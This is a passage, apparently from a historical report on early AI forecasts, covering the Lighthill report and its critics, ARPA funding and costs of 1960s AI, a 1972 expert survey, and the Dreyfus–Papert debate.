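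These replies show that Lighthill defined the middle part of the field unfairly, but they give much weaker evidence that this part was making progress. Michie conceded that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was "at a primitive stage". Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, asked whether there were general principles to find. He could point to one, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about searches that use an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and he doubted that there were many more.

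Needham also rejected the argument that B's by-products had justified it. Sutherland had credited B with programming techniques and with the insight that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before considering its meaning. Needham had come across that insight sixteen years earlier, when it was no longer new, and he thought people were wrong to dismiss machine translation research as intellectually worthless. McCarthy partly agreed with him about by-products. The LISP programming language and time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once, had come out of AI, but McCarthy thought others might have developed their central ideas without AI.

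Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who ran a theoretical psychology unit at Edinburgh, offered a different justification. He thought AI's main scientific value was that a theory of thinking written as a program has to be precise, and its defects show as soon as the program runs. He suggested the name "cognitive science" for the subjects that would benefit. He agreed with much of Lighthill's survey but thought that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware, and that the best work, including SHRDLU, concerned its software. On this view AI could be worth funding even if it never produced a general-purpose machine, so his defence of the research does not support the forecasts.

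### Whether the field had overlooked the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed the disappointments on a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". McCarthy replied that researchers had recognised the problem from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually means a device for reducing it. Sutherland wrote that AI researchers had known about it for years. The record supports them, since Shannon had published his figures for chess in 1950.

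McCarthy's point also limits what anyone can conclude from the combinatorial explosion. If researchers had designed heuristic programs to get round it, its existence alone doesn't show that the next attempt will fail. Lighthill had to show that such attempts would keep failing. Sutherland called Lighthill's argument for this "almost an act of faith", because nobody could yet know how large a body of knowledge a program with good heuristics might handle.

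Lighthill's better argument was that the heuristics that worked were specific to one subject and people had to write them. This argument does not depend on who first noticed the combinatorial explosion. His critics conceded most of the facts. Sutherland saw no solution in sight for getting a program to create its own heuristics. McCarthy admitted that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He also said that belief in two general schemes, the General Problem Solver and PLANNER (the language behind SHRDLU), had led to published predictions with dates, and that the inventors of both schemes "were mistaken" about what the schemes could do.

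Lighthill saw the need for hand-written knowledge as a failure, while McCarthy saw it as a stage in the research. McCarthy thought the field's central problem was finding ways to represent knowledge of the world in a program, and that researchers had to make progress on it before programs could acquire knowledge for themselves. The evidence available in 1973 was consistent with both views. But an official deciding whether to expect general machine intelligence by 1980 did not have to choose between them, because both sides agreed that no general method yet existed. That agreement is stronger evidence than Lighthill's verdict alone, since McCarthy and Sutherland had strong reasons to resist that conclusion.

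McCarthy also had a good answer to the example of the landing system. The system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and the runway was guaranteed to be straight and clear. A system landing on an unprepared dirt strip would need AI to tell the strip from a road and notice cows and potholes. Conventional engineering had succeeded in a simplified world that airports could afford to build, much as SHRDLU had succeeded in a simplified world of its own.

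McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote that much of the field suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what it teaches. He judged AI "only moderately successful" so far. His criticism is close to Lighthill's complaint about B.

### The televised debate

In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC broadcast the debate. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalls pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, a leading expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy was "completely floored" and regretted that the BBC cut the exchange,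 because it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

McCarthy was writing seventeen years later and misdates the debate to 1974, so the wording is uncertain. If he remembered the substance correctly, it is a real problem for the report. According to McCarthy, researchers went on to make considerable advances on turbulence, so a standard that would have closed down that research as well as AI cannot distinguish slow progress from none.

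### How Lighthill's forecasts turned out

Lighthill made forecasts for the whole world over the 25 years to 1997. Lam (1990), a former civil servant rather than an AI researcher, reviewed his judgements in *Lighthill 17 years on* and concluded that Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. Lighthill's forecasts held up less well between then and 1997.

| Subject | Lighthill's view in 1972 | What had happened by 1997 | Result |
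|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose intelligence | Unrealistic before 2000 | Nobody had built it | Right |
| Specialised automation | Would advance fastest when tied to a practical field | Companies used expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to one subject | Right |
| Teaching programs that write their own material | Too early to begin in the 1970s | Still experimental in 1990, according to Lam | Right |
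| Chess | Discouraging; masters won easily | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 | Too pessimistic |
| Handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Banks used neural networks to read cheques | Wrong |
| Ordinary speech | Spending "wholly wasted" | Programs for continuous dictation were on sale | Wrong |
| Machine translation | Poor commercial prospects | Several systems were on sale, though people edited the output | Mostly wrong |
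| AI as one field | Would split apart | Specialities drifted apart, but the field survived | Mostly wrong |

Some of these entries are a little harsh. Lighthill was describing the state of chess, handwriting and speech recognition in 1972, and he gave no dates for them. But he was advising funders, who would reasonably have read "completely out of reach" as advice not to fund the work. Lam still found him mostly right about handwriting and speech in 1990, when there were prototypes with vocabularies of about 2,000 words but no product for continuous speech. An assessment made then would have come only a few years too early to see the change.

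Lighthill understood how chess programs would work better than he understood how well they would come to play. Deep Blue combined speed with a scoring formula that drew heavily on human expertise, which fit the division of labour he had described. McCarthy was too optimistic about the timing, and he lost a £250 bet on chess programs when it came due in 1978.

Handwriting and speech recognition are stronger evidence against Lighthill's argument, because the successful systems learned much of what they needed from examples. He had inferred from twenty-five years of results that programs succeed only when people build in detailed knowledge, and he thought machine learning would work only on very small problems. He discussed neural networks mainly as a way to understand the brain. Lam observed that by the late 1980s computer scientists were using simplified neural networks for tasks such as recognising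 patterns, the kind of exchange between brain research and automation that Lighthill had thought unproductive.

In a 1986 interview, Lighthill said that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". Michie wrote that the prediction of a split had failed, and Lam also thought Lighthill had been too reluctant to see the field as a whole. Some researchers suspected that the report had helped cause the slow progress it predicted. Lam ruled this out because most AI research took place outside Britain. That is a fair defence of the forecasts, but as Michie objected, it leaves out the damage in Britain.

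Someone who relied on the report in 1973 would have correctly rejected forecasts of general machine intelligence by 1980 or 1990. But the report was a poor guide to which narrower problems machines would solve, because Lighthill was nearly as discouraging about speech as about all-purpose robots.

### What happened to AI in Britain

Michie's best-known project was FREDDY, an Edinburgh robot that could assemble simple objects. It lost its funding in February 1973, before the council published Lighthill's report in April. The report may still have caused the decision, because it had circulated privately among government departments and the council had discussed it in 1972. Michie blamed the report, and he also had a grievance about Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh. By his 1990 account, Lighthill asked to see the robot but did not want the project's leaders to run it or explain it.

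Edinburgh's AI groups had problems before Lighthill reviewed the field. The historian James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, wrote that the groups had made enemies in departments with heavy teaching loads through their concentration of talent, their publicity and their emphasis on research. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, a year before Flowers approached Lighthill. In a private 1982 letter, Lighthill blamed difficulties at Edinburgh for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. He claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" by allowing the university to reorganise while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

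Michie remembered that funding collapsed and trained researchers had to look for work, mostly overseas. Both men were defending their own conduct, so neither is a neutral witness. The dates suggest that the report strengthened the position of people at Edinburgh who already wanted a change. It cannot have started the quarrels, but it probably made their outcome much worse for Michie's group.

The effect across Britain went beyond what Lighthill had recommended. He proposed no budget cuts and supported work in both A and C. Needham had warned that it would be "disastrous" to conclude that AI was bad and should not be supported, and equally disastrous to give it privileged access to money. Even Sutherland, who wanted generous support for a few good people, thought Britain had too few first-class researchers to justify spending a large sum, such as £1 million, at once. In May 1973 Nilsson and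 ten other researchers in the United States wrote to Flowers to protest.

Lam, who had sat on a government research board, offers a plausible explanation of how a nuanced report did so much damage. Board members who knew little about a subject waited for someone to express a strong opinion and then formed a consensus around it. Lam writes that most people in the scientific establishment had not read Lighthill's report but knew that he was against AI.

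A later introduction to the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade, although AI research continued. Of the four published replies to the report, Needham's had supported Lighthill most strongly. In October 1982 Needham and another Cambridge scientist, Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, reviewed the field in Britain and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

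After Japan announced a large computing project, the government's Alvey Programme brought new money. Its officials called the subject "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which Michie took as a way to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". An official reviewer estimated that the programme had added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI research.

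## Who paid for 1960s AI, and what it cost and earned

The Defense Department paid for most of the American AI effort, which was far larger than Britain's. An observer in the 1960s could have asked the same questions about AI that people ask about a young company: who is paying, whether customers are buying and whether costs are falling. The answers would have looked bad, but so would the answers for several technologies that later succeeded.

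### Early grants and ARPA's budget

AI research cost little at first. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the Dartmouth workshop $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries, and companies paid their own researchers. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist. At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky made a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory, who gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" if they would supervise graduate students.

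The scale of funding changed in 1962, when ARPA opened an office for computing research under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, the office's budget was $9 million in 1962, $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970, growth of about 12% a year. Licklider remembered starting with about $14 million (Aspray and Norberg, *J. C. R. Licklider Interview*, 1988). He also managed some money for behavioural science, which may explain part of the difference.

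These budgets covered much more than AI. Licklider's priority was interactive computing, in which a person works at a terminal and gets answers at once instead of handing in punched cards and waiting. Computers were too expensive to give each person one, so people had to share them through time-sharing. Eight of the first nine organisations the office funded in 1963 had some connection with time-sharing (Kita, 2003, *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*).

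Licklider told Aspray and Norberg that Minsky and McCarthy saw interactive computing mainly as a convenient way to write AI programs. Licklider himself expected "a considerable interval" before machines took over from human thinking, and wanted to give people good tools in the meantime. ARPA's growing budget was therefore not an endorsement of Simon's or Minsky's predicted dates, though an outsider could easily have mistaken it for one.

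### Project MAC and the other centres

ARPA's best-known grant went to Project MAC at MIT in 1963. MIT's *Fact Sheet on Project MAC* (1964) puts the initial contract at $2,220,000. The fact sheet describes a time-shared computer that 24 people could use at once from remote terminals, and does not mention artificial intelligence.

Yet about a third of the money went to AI. The National Research Council puts the project's budget at $2.3 million a year, so AI received roughly $770,000 a year, with few specific objectives attached. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a student history based largely on interviews, also reports a share of one third.

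Project MAC received $25 million between 1963 and 1970. If a third of that went to AI, the total was about $8.3 million. This may be too high, because Jerome Saltzer, whom Chiou and colleagues interviewed, recalled that a large time-sharing system called Multics was "soaking up all of the money" by the late 1960s. The National Research Council mentions $1 million for MIT's AI laboratory through Project MAC, without saying which years it covers. That can hardly be the total, since a third of Project MAC's funding would have exceeded $1 million within two years. Even $8.3 million is well below the $12 or $13 million that Hutchins thinks the government spent on machine translation.

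Carnegie and Stanford were ARPA's other main university centres for AI. At Carnegie, Newell and Simon had run modest projects with Air Force and Navy money, and Newell later wrote that funding on ARPA's scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings". In 1965, two years after McCarthy arrived at Stanford, ARPA increased the university's funding enough to pay for better computers and five large team projects. The National Research Council gives no dollar figures for either university. From 1966 ARPA also funded a group at the Stanford Research Institute, which built the robot Shakey.

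### How ARPA judged proposals

The National Science Foundation asked outside scientists to review proposals, but ARPA's computing office did not. A programme manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, the head of the office and the director of ARPA. Managers often approached researchers themselves. The historians Roland and Shiman, whom the Good Science Project quotes, write that Licklider might call someone and ask if they would be interested in doing a project.

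Licklider looked for very bright people interested in his area. When a good researcher could not write a good proposal, Licklider sometimes "practically wrote the proposal" himself, because he could not persuade the researcher to include milestones. He recalled taking one project from concept to contract in two weeks. A colonel on his staff listened to uninvited salesmen, and perhaps one in 30 or 40 had something worth funding. Laboratories received large sums, which their directors divided as they saw fit.

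This system had advantages. The managers knew the field, and contracts lasting several years let graduate students finish their doctorates. But ARPA examined researchers much more closely before funding them than it examined their results afterwards. Licklider stayed for only two years, which he considered too short for anything significant. He needed demonstrations as much as the researchers did, so he funded projects that were already under way and would provide "something for people to look at".

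The military was supposed to be the eventual customer. Licklider argued in 1964 that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems, which help officers follow events and direct their forces. But he told Aspray and Norberg that the operational military "didn't really care much about research programs", and that the people who developed military equipment weren't part of his circle.

One Pentagon official did make a specific request, asking Licklider to link 24 databases and a terminal that was connected to nothing. Licklider found that most of the databases were in an unsuitable form and that transcribing the records would cost millions of dollars, so he told the official, in effect, to wait ten years.

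That was a reasonable decision for someone running a basic research programme. But an official with 24 databases would soon have noticed whether a system worked, and AI had few such users outside machine translation.

### What changed after the Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent" connection to a specific military function. The restriction was short-lived, and some programme managers expected to get round it by rewriting their project descriptions.

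The pressure for practical results lasted longer. In the same year Lawrence Roberts became head of ARPA's computing office, and he gave AI a formal programme with its own line in the budget. Researchers now had to write more interim reports and justify their work by its military use. By the early 1970s more than half the office's budget went to "exploratory development" rather than basic research.

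The National Research Council found that ARPA's funding for the main AI laboratories, at Carnegie, MIT and Stanford, did not "even diminish much" because of the amendment. Later, after the Lighthill report, a panel reviewed ARPA's AI programme, and the agency moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute in particular. But Saul Amarel, who later ran ARPA's computing office, maintained that Lighthill's report "didn't affect this country".

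Funding cuts are poor evidence about whether AI was working, because Congress was reacting to the war and to military influence on universities, and the amendment applied to all defence research. In 1975 the Defense Department's funding for mathematics and computer science as a whole reached its lowest point in two decades.

The demand for results gave AI a measurable target. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding, against the advice of a committee led by John Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC. Roberts wanted a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that could understand any speaker. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, reduced the goal to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

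Five years later, a Carnegie system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. Nobody could be certain, because ARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed on the tests in advance. ARPA ended the programme during the dispute. When it resumed large-scale funding in 1984, it first agreed on the evaluation methods with the researchers.

### What 1960s AI sold

AI itself had almost no sales in the 1960s. In 1985 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described expert systems, which mostly reached the market in the 1980s, as "the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research".

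IBM had seemed the company most likely to sell AI early on. It employed Samuel and Gelernter, sent researchers to Dartmouth and hired McCarthy for a time. According to the National Research Council, IBM's interest then declined, and an internal report of about 1960 "took a strong position against broad support for AI". Some work on checkers and chess continued.

The National Research Council covers the report in one sentence, without citing a source or giving IBM's reasons. IBM may have doubted the science, or it may simply have seen no market. The report would be valuable evidence if it showed that the company best placed to profit from AI had examined the methods and found them inadequate.

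A few years later, IBM misjudged time-sharing. It was unwilling to modify its machines for Project MAC's second time-sharing system, so MIT bought from General Electric. The project's early results then convinced IBM that it had to offer time-sharing after all. An observer who took IBM's reluctance as a warning sign would therefore have rightly doubted the AI forecasts, but would also have dismissed time-sharing by mistake.

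DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill admired, was among the most useful AI programs begun in the decade. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan started it at Stanford in 1965, initially with money from NASA, which hoped to send unmanned craft to other planets. The program rivalled expert chemists on certain classes of molecule. Its use led to papers in chemistry journals, and Stanford later licensed a program descended from part of it for commercial use.

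Symbolic algebra developed similarly, from SAINT, which solved examination problems, to MACSYMA. Both lines of work produced something specialists wanted to use, but in the 1960s they were still research projects funded by grants.

### Successful technologies that also lived on grants

A lack of revenue is not a good warning sign, because several computing projects of the period that later succeeded also earned no money at the same stage.

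| Technology | Government money | Early users | Civilian income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlwind, a computer that responded in real time | $17.4 million from the Navy and Air Force | Air-defence centres, from 1958 | $25 million in royalties to MIT for its memory |
| Time-sharing | $25 million for Project MAC alone | Researchers across MIT, by 1964 | An industry worth $20 million by 1967 |
| ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet | Part of ARPA's computing budget | 23 connected computers in 1971 | None at first |
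| AI at MIT | At most about $8 million through Project MAC | Mainly its builders | Almost none |

For several years, the Whirlwind computer would have looked like a worse investment than AI. Its planned cost rose from $875,000 to almost $3 million, and the Navy intended to cut its annual budget by more than three quarters in 1951. The Air Force rescued it as the basis for SAGE, a network for detecting Soviet bombers. SAGE was outdated by the time it was finished because missiles had become the main threat. But IBM earned over $500 million building SAGE's computers, and American Airlines' reservation system drew on the same technology.

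The early buyers of integrated circuits were largely missile and space programmes, so integrated circuits would also have failed a strict test of civilian revenue.

AI's lack of revenue in 1963 showed only that the field was young. By 1967 the comparison with time-sharing was more informative, because both had received ARPA money through the same project and about twenty firms were already competing to sell time-sharing to businesses. But a lack of revenue would still have been a false alarm about the ARPANET, which had nothing to sell when it began operating a few years later.

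Use by outsiders is a better test than revenue because it can appear before there is anything to sell. In January 1964, less than a year after its contract began, Project MAC was running its computer around the clock five days a week to meet demand from its research groups. The groups did not have to buy the service, so their use is weaker evidence than sales, but they were using it for their own work. The ARPANET grew from 4 connected computers to 23 within a year. In AI, by contrast, outside use came mainly from specialists, such as the chemists who used DENDRAL. This was a reason to expect more specialist programs, but not general intelligence.

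### Cheaper computers and the cost of a useful result

Computing got cheaper in the 1960s, although critics sometimes say that 1960s AI did not get cheaper as a healthy technology does. Around 1960, Licklider and his colleagues estimated that the amount of computing a dollar could buy was doubling every two years. Roberts collected data on this later in the decade. As Licklider remembered the results, computers improved by a factor of 1.4 a year within one kind of technology and 1.56 a year when the best machine of any kind was counted. Over ten years, those rates compound to improvements of 29 and 85 times.

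As computers became cheaper, American sales of computing equipment rose from $1.5 billion in 1960 to $10.5 billion in 1970, according to the National Research Council. A company could write a payroll program once and run it every month, so cheaper machines reduced the cost of processing each payroll.

AI benefited much less, partly because of the combinatorial explosion. Ten years of progress at the slower of Roberts's two rates let a chess program using exhaustive search look only about one step further ahead (log 29 / log 35 = 0.95).

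The other obstacle was human labour. In machine translation, the one case with good figures, running the computer accounted for less than a tenth of the Air Force's costs. The familiar results for the demonstration programs are scores and running times, such as SAINT's two minutes per integral. These figures exclude the programming, which a buyer would have had to pay for again in each new subject. DENDRAL took chemists, geneticists and computer scientists almost ten years, but its cost per chemical structure would also depend on how many structures users asked it to find.

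One set of translation costs can't show a trend, so it would be too strong to say that the cost per useful result in AI did not fall. An observer could have asked which part of the cost was largest and whether anything was reducing it. Symbolic algebra did well on this test despite its hand-written rules, because the rules of calculus don't change and every user can share them.

Speech recognition shows that a program's extreme slowness can be a false alarm. In the late 1970s James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie, had a program at IBM that could recognise 1,000 words but took about an hour to decode one sentence. To keep up with someone saying a four-second sentence, it had to become 900 times faster. That is almost ten doublings in speed, or about twenty years at Licklider's rate of one doubling every two years.

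In 1997 the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, began selling a program that took continuous dictation on a personal computer, with a 23,000-word vocabulary. The close match is partly luck, since their methods had improved and a personal computer is not a mainframe. But their approach relied on statistics about sounds and word sequences rather than hand-written rules of grammar, and its main cost was computing time. An observer in 1978 who knew this had reason to expect the cost to fall as computers got faster. The same reasoning did not apply to SHRDLU, because its main cost was programming.

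## What sceptics and surveys said at the time

Many informed people at the time disagreed with Simon and Minsky's forecasts. An observer would have found it hard to decide whom to believe, because the optimists were leading experts and some of the sceptics argued badly.

### The 1972 survey

The earliest known poll on when machines would reach human level dates from 1972. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports that it asked 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States, all working in or near machine intelligence, how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the answers as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50. Nearly three quarters therefore expected such a system after 1992.

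Sources differ on how many people answered, though the difference barely affects the overall results. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) gives 63 respondents. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives five values read off Michie's graph: 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25. It labels them as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. The percentages that Muehlhauser gives fit 60 answers, split 16, 19 and 25, and no other total between 55 and 67 produces all three percentages after rounding. The most likely explanation is that 67 people took part and a few skipped this question.

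A bigger problem is that nobody knows how the pollsters chose the respondents. Michie does not say, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll. The respondents also seem to have had only five answers to choose from (5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years), so anyone who expected to wait 35 years would have had to pick 20 or 50. The pollsters did not ask how confident they were. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that he could only record "samples of subjective opinion".

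A rough poll from 1972 suggests that the famous forecasts were not typical. The median answer was that human-level AI would take 50 years, arriving in 2022. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the poll with six public statements from before 1980, all of which expected human-level AI in less than 30 years. According to Grace, the poll's median was also a longer wait than in almost every survey taken between then and 2015. People with exciting forecasts are probably more likely to publish them, which would explain part of the gap. But most of the best-known statements are older than the poll, and researchers may have become more cautious in between, so we don't know what a poll in 1957 would have found.

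The poll also shows that optimism extended beyond a few enthusiasts, since more than a quarter of these scientists wrongly expected machines to reach adult human intelligence by 1992. Asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, but most of the others called it substantial.

Researchers also had reasons to be careful about what they said. In June 1972 ten of them, including Michie and McCarthy, met at Lake Como to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. They said it was too early to speculate about these effects. Powell (2023) argues that this was disingenuous and connects it with threats to their funding.

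The 1973 poll could have helped someone weigh Minsky's forecast for the 1990s, but it came five years too late to help judge Simon's ten-year predictions. Observers in the 1960s had to rely on individual critics.

### Pierce and Shannon in 1961

John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, ran research at Bell Laboratories when he gave a lecture on computers in 1961. He began by admitting that he was not an expert on them, then described the limits of the AI programs of the day. McCarthy and Minsky attended the discussion afterwards, which Muehlhauser quotes at length.

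McCarthy accepted what Pierce had said about present uses of computers but called his general picture "almost completely false", because it was static and took no account of how computers would improve. Minsky went further. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match human intelligence "in fairly broad areas". He was also willing to bet that a 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. (By Muehlhauser's figures, a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704.)

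Pierce replied that these were "nice bets", but asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see them settled. He objected that nobody could disprove a prediction about the distant future, so it was useless for deciding anything now. He did not claim that the machines were impossible. McCarthy was right that computers would improve enormously, but this did not answer Pierce's question about dates.

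Claude Shannon, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop with McCarthy and Minsky, took part in the same discussion. He said that a friend, Ed Moore, had once charted scientists by how far they believed computers could think. Moore had placed Shannon "a little left of center", on the side of the believers, and Shannon put Pierce close to the middle.

Shannon's doubts were about existing computers, which he said were good at long calculations and bad at "pattern recognition, judgment, insight, and the like". He suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating would need a different kind of machine, whose components worked in groups and had no easily described individual jobs. He thought such a machine would be very hard to invent.

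In a 1963 article he expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years. He expected little from simulated networks of nerve cells in that time unless neurophysiology had a breakthrough. He described AI research so far as "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling", and thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came at all.

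These forecasts have held up well. Today's neural networks spread computation over many components, although they run on ordinary digital chips rather than a new type of computer. Muehlhauser thinks he would have taken Shannon very seriously at the time, since Shannon's reputation was probably greater than Simon's or Minsky's. Shannon was also hard to dismiss as hostile to AI, because he had helped found the field and written one of its first papers on chess.

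Pierce was less reliable about what a task required than about dates. In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he attacked research on speech recognition and argued that machines would stay very limited at it unless they understood language roughly as a native speaker does. The dictation programs of the 1990s had no such understanding and worked by statistics.

### Dreyfus on four stalled fields

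Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, gave an informal talk at the RAND Corporation in August 1964. RAND published an expanded version at the end of 1965 as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). In it, Dreyfus argued that AI had a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties", using four fields as examples.

| Field | Early success | Difficulty by 1965 |
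|---|---|---|
| Game playing | Samuel's checkers program; legal chess on a small board in 1956 | Chess programs used the full board but still played badly |
| Problem solving | The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver | Newell wrote in 1962 that most problems in organising such programs were still unsolved to some extent |
| Translation | Automatic dictionaries, from 1954 | Programs could not reliably use context to choose a word's meaning |
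| Pattern recognition | Programs that read Morse code and hand-printed letters | People still had to choose most of the features for programs to look for |

The last row does not fit the pattern well, because Dreyfus wrote that pattern recognition had "no simple early successes". He included the field because he thought progress in the other three depended on it.

Dreyfus's most useful evidence came from checking what people had claimed. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had praised Gelernter's geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. The proof showed that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and Dreyfus traced it back to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300. Gelernter had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but the three years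 had passed without any such proofs.

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon described their chess program as "good in the opening" but not yet fully debugged. Other writers soon claimed that machines could already play a good game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves. Anyone could have checked these claims in a library, without needing a theory of the mind.

Dreyfus also had such a theory. He argued that people process information in three ways that the programs lacked:

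- **Fringe consciousness** lets people take account of things they are not attending to. In a transcript that Simon had published, a chess player says he notices that his opponent's rook is undefended. He has not gone through the pieces one by one. Something about the whole board draws him to that area, and only then does he start working through moves.
- **Essence/accident discrimination** is the ability to see which features of a problem matter. While working on a logic problem, one of Newell and Simon's subjects went back and corrected an earlier step. The General Problem Solver had nothing that corresponded to this. Newell and Simon suggested giving it some hindsight about its past actions, but Dreyfus answered that a program that rechecked every past step would get nowhere, so it would also have to know which steps were worth rechecking.
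- **Ambiguity tolerance** is the ability to use context to understand a word or sentence without listing all its possible meanings.

Dreyfus's descriptions fit the problems others were reporting. Bar-Hillel and Winograd both found that programs could not use the knowledge relevant to a sentence, and theorem provers could not filter out irrelevant axioms. But Dreyfus had shown only that people and programs worked differently, not that a program needed the human method to get the same result.

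He made that claim anyway. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and concluded that digital computers could handle only two of them. Significant progress in the other two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. He wrote that the boundary was near and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion".

### The first-step fallacy

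The first-step fallacy is to treat early success on easy cases as evidence that the same approach will lead to the final goal. Dreyfus found it in the anthology *Computers and Thought*. Its editors, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

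Dreyfus took the underlying argument, that early researchers had solved only the easiest problems, from Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey. Bar-Hillel also spoke of "the fallacy of the first step", arguing that it is usually much easier to go from not doing something at all to doing it badly than from doing it badly to doing it well. Dreyfus later credited him with the idea. By 1982 the term had appeared in a *Fortune* article warning readers about the next wave of enthusiasm for AI.

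Spotting the fallacy does not settle whether a technology will fail. The Wright brothers' first flight was also a small step, yet aircraft reached the goal by roughly the same route, as did chess programs. The obvious test is whether progress continues after the first success. A tree-climber soon stops getting higher, which is why Dreyfus's case depended so heavily on showing that the four fields had stalled.

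### Papert's reply and the chess match

Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, attacked this part of Dreyfus's case in a long memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. A limit would matter to research only if Dreyfus could show where it was, and for that he relied on the supposed stagnation.

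Papert denied that progress had stalled. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest papers, so he had naturally found early successes and little after them. The chess program still had bugs when it lost to a child.

Before writing the memo, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a newer program, written by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. A computing newsletter printed the game, adding only Dreyfus's words from 1965: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. This was a fair reading of that sentence, but he had also cited the weakness of chess programs as evidence that a boundary was near, and the best program had improved a good deal within two years of his paper.

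Papert also found an arithmetic error in Dreyfus's argument. Dreyfus had written that computers did well at checkers and badly at chess because a checkers program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert put the average number of legal moves at seven. That gives $7^{20}$, or about $8 \times 10^{16}$, sequences, which would take 2,500 years to examine at a million a second. Samuel's checkers program could not have done this, so the difference between the two games was a matter of degree. Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'", and that he judged all possible computers by the tiny machines of the first decade.

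Dreyfus had also listed machines for reading print among the field's disappointments. Papert answered that several dozen kinds were on sale by 1968, and that the remaining problem was to make them cheaper than employing a typist.

Papert attributed AI's modest results to the small scale of its experiments. He thought an intelligent system would need a great deal of knowledge, perhaps more than one programmer could put into one computer. Most of the experiments Dreyfus discussed had taken less programming than a new computer language does, so Papert saw no reason to draw "general and profound conclusions" from their failures.

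This is a good answer to Dreyfus, but it also weakens the optimists' case. If experiments are too small for their failures to matter, their successes can't show much about general intelligence either. Simon had based his forecasts on programs of this kind.

Papert's account of progress had another weakness. He compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built whole aircraft and their successors worked on specialised problems such as metals. An outsider might mistake this maturity for stagnation. This can happen, but researchers in a stalled field could give the same explanation. Papert said that the machines' performance was enough to prove steady progress. He was right about chess, but he gave much less evidence that programs were becoming more general. Four years later, he and Minsky wrote that each of their toy programs could do only one kind of thing.

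By 1968, someone who had read both Dreyfus and Papert could have concluded that AI was improving at particular tasks but that nobody had shown comparable progress towards general intelligence. But Papert's memo was marked as a draft, not for distribution. Muehlhauser found that, apart from this memo, AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus, and that the responses they did make often misrepresented claims anyone could check in his paper.

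### Whether forty hours of study would have been enough

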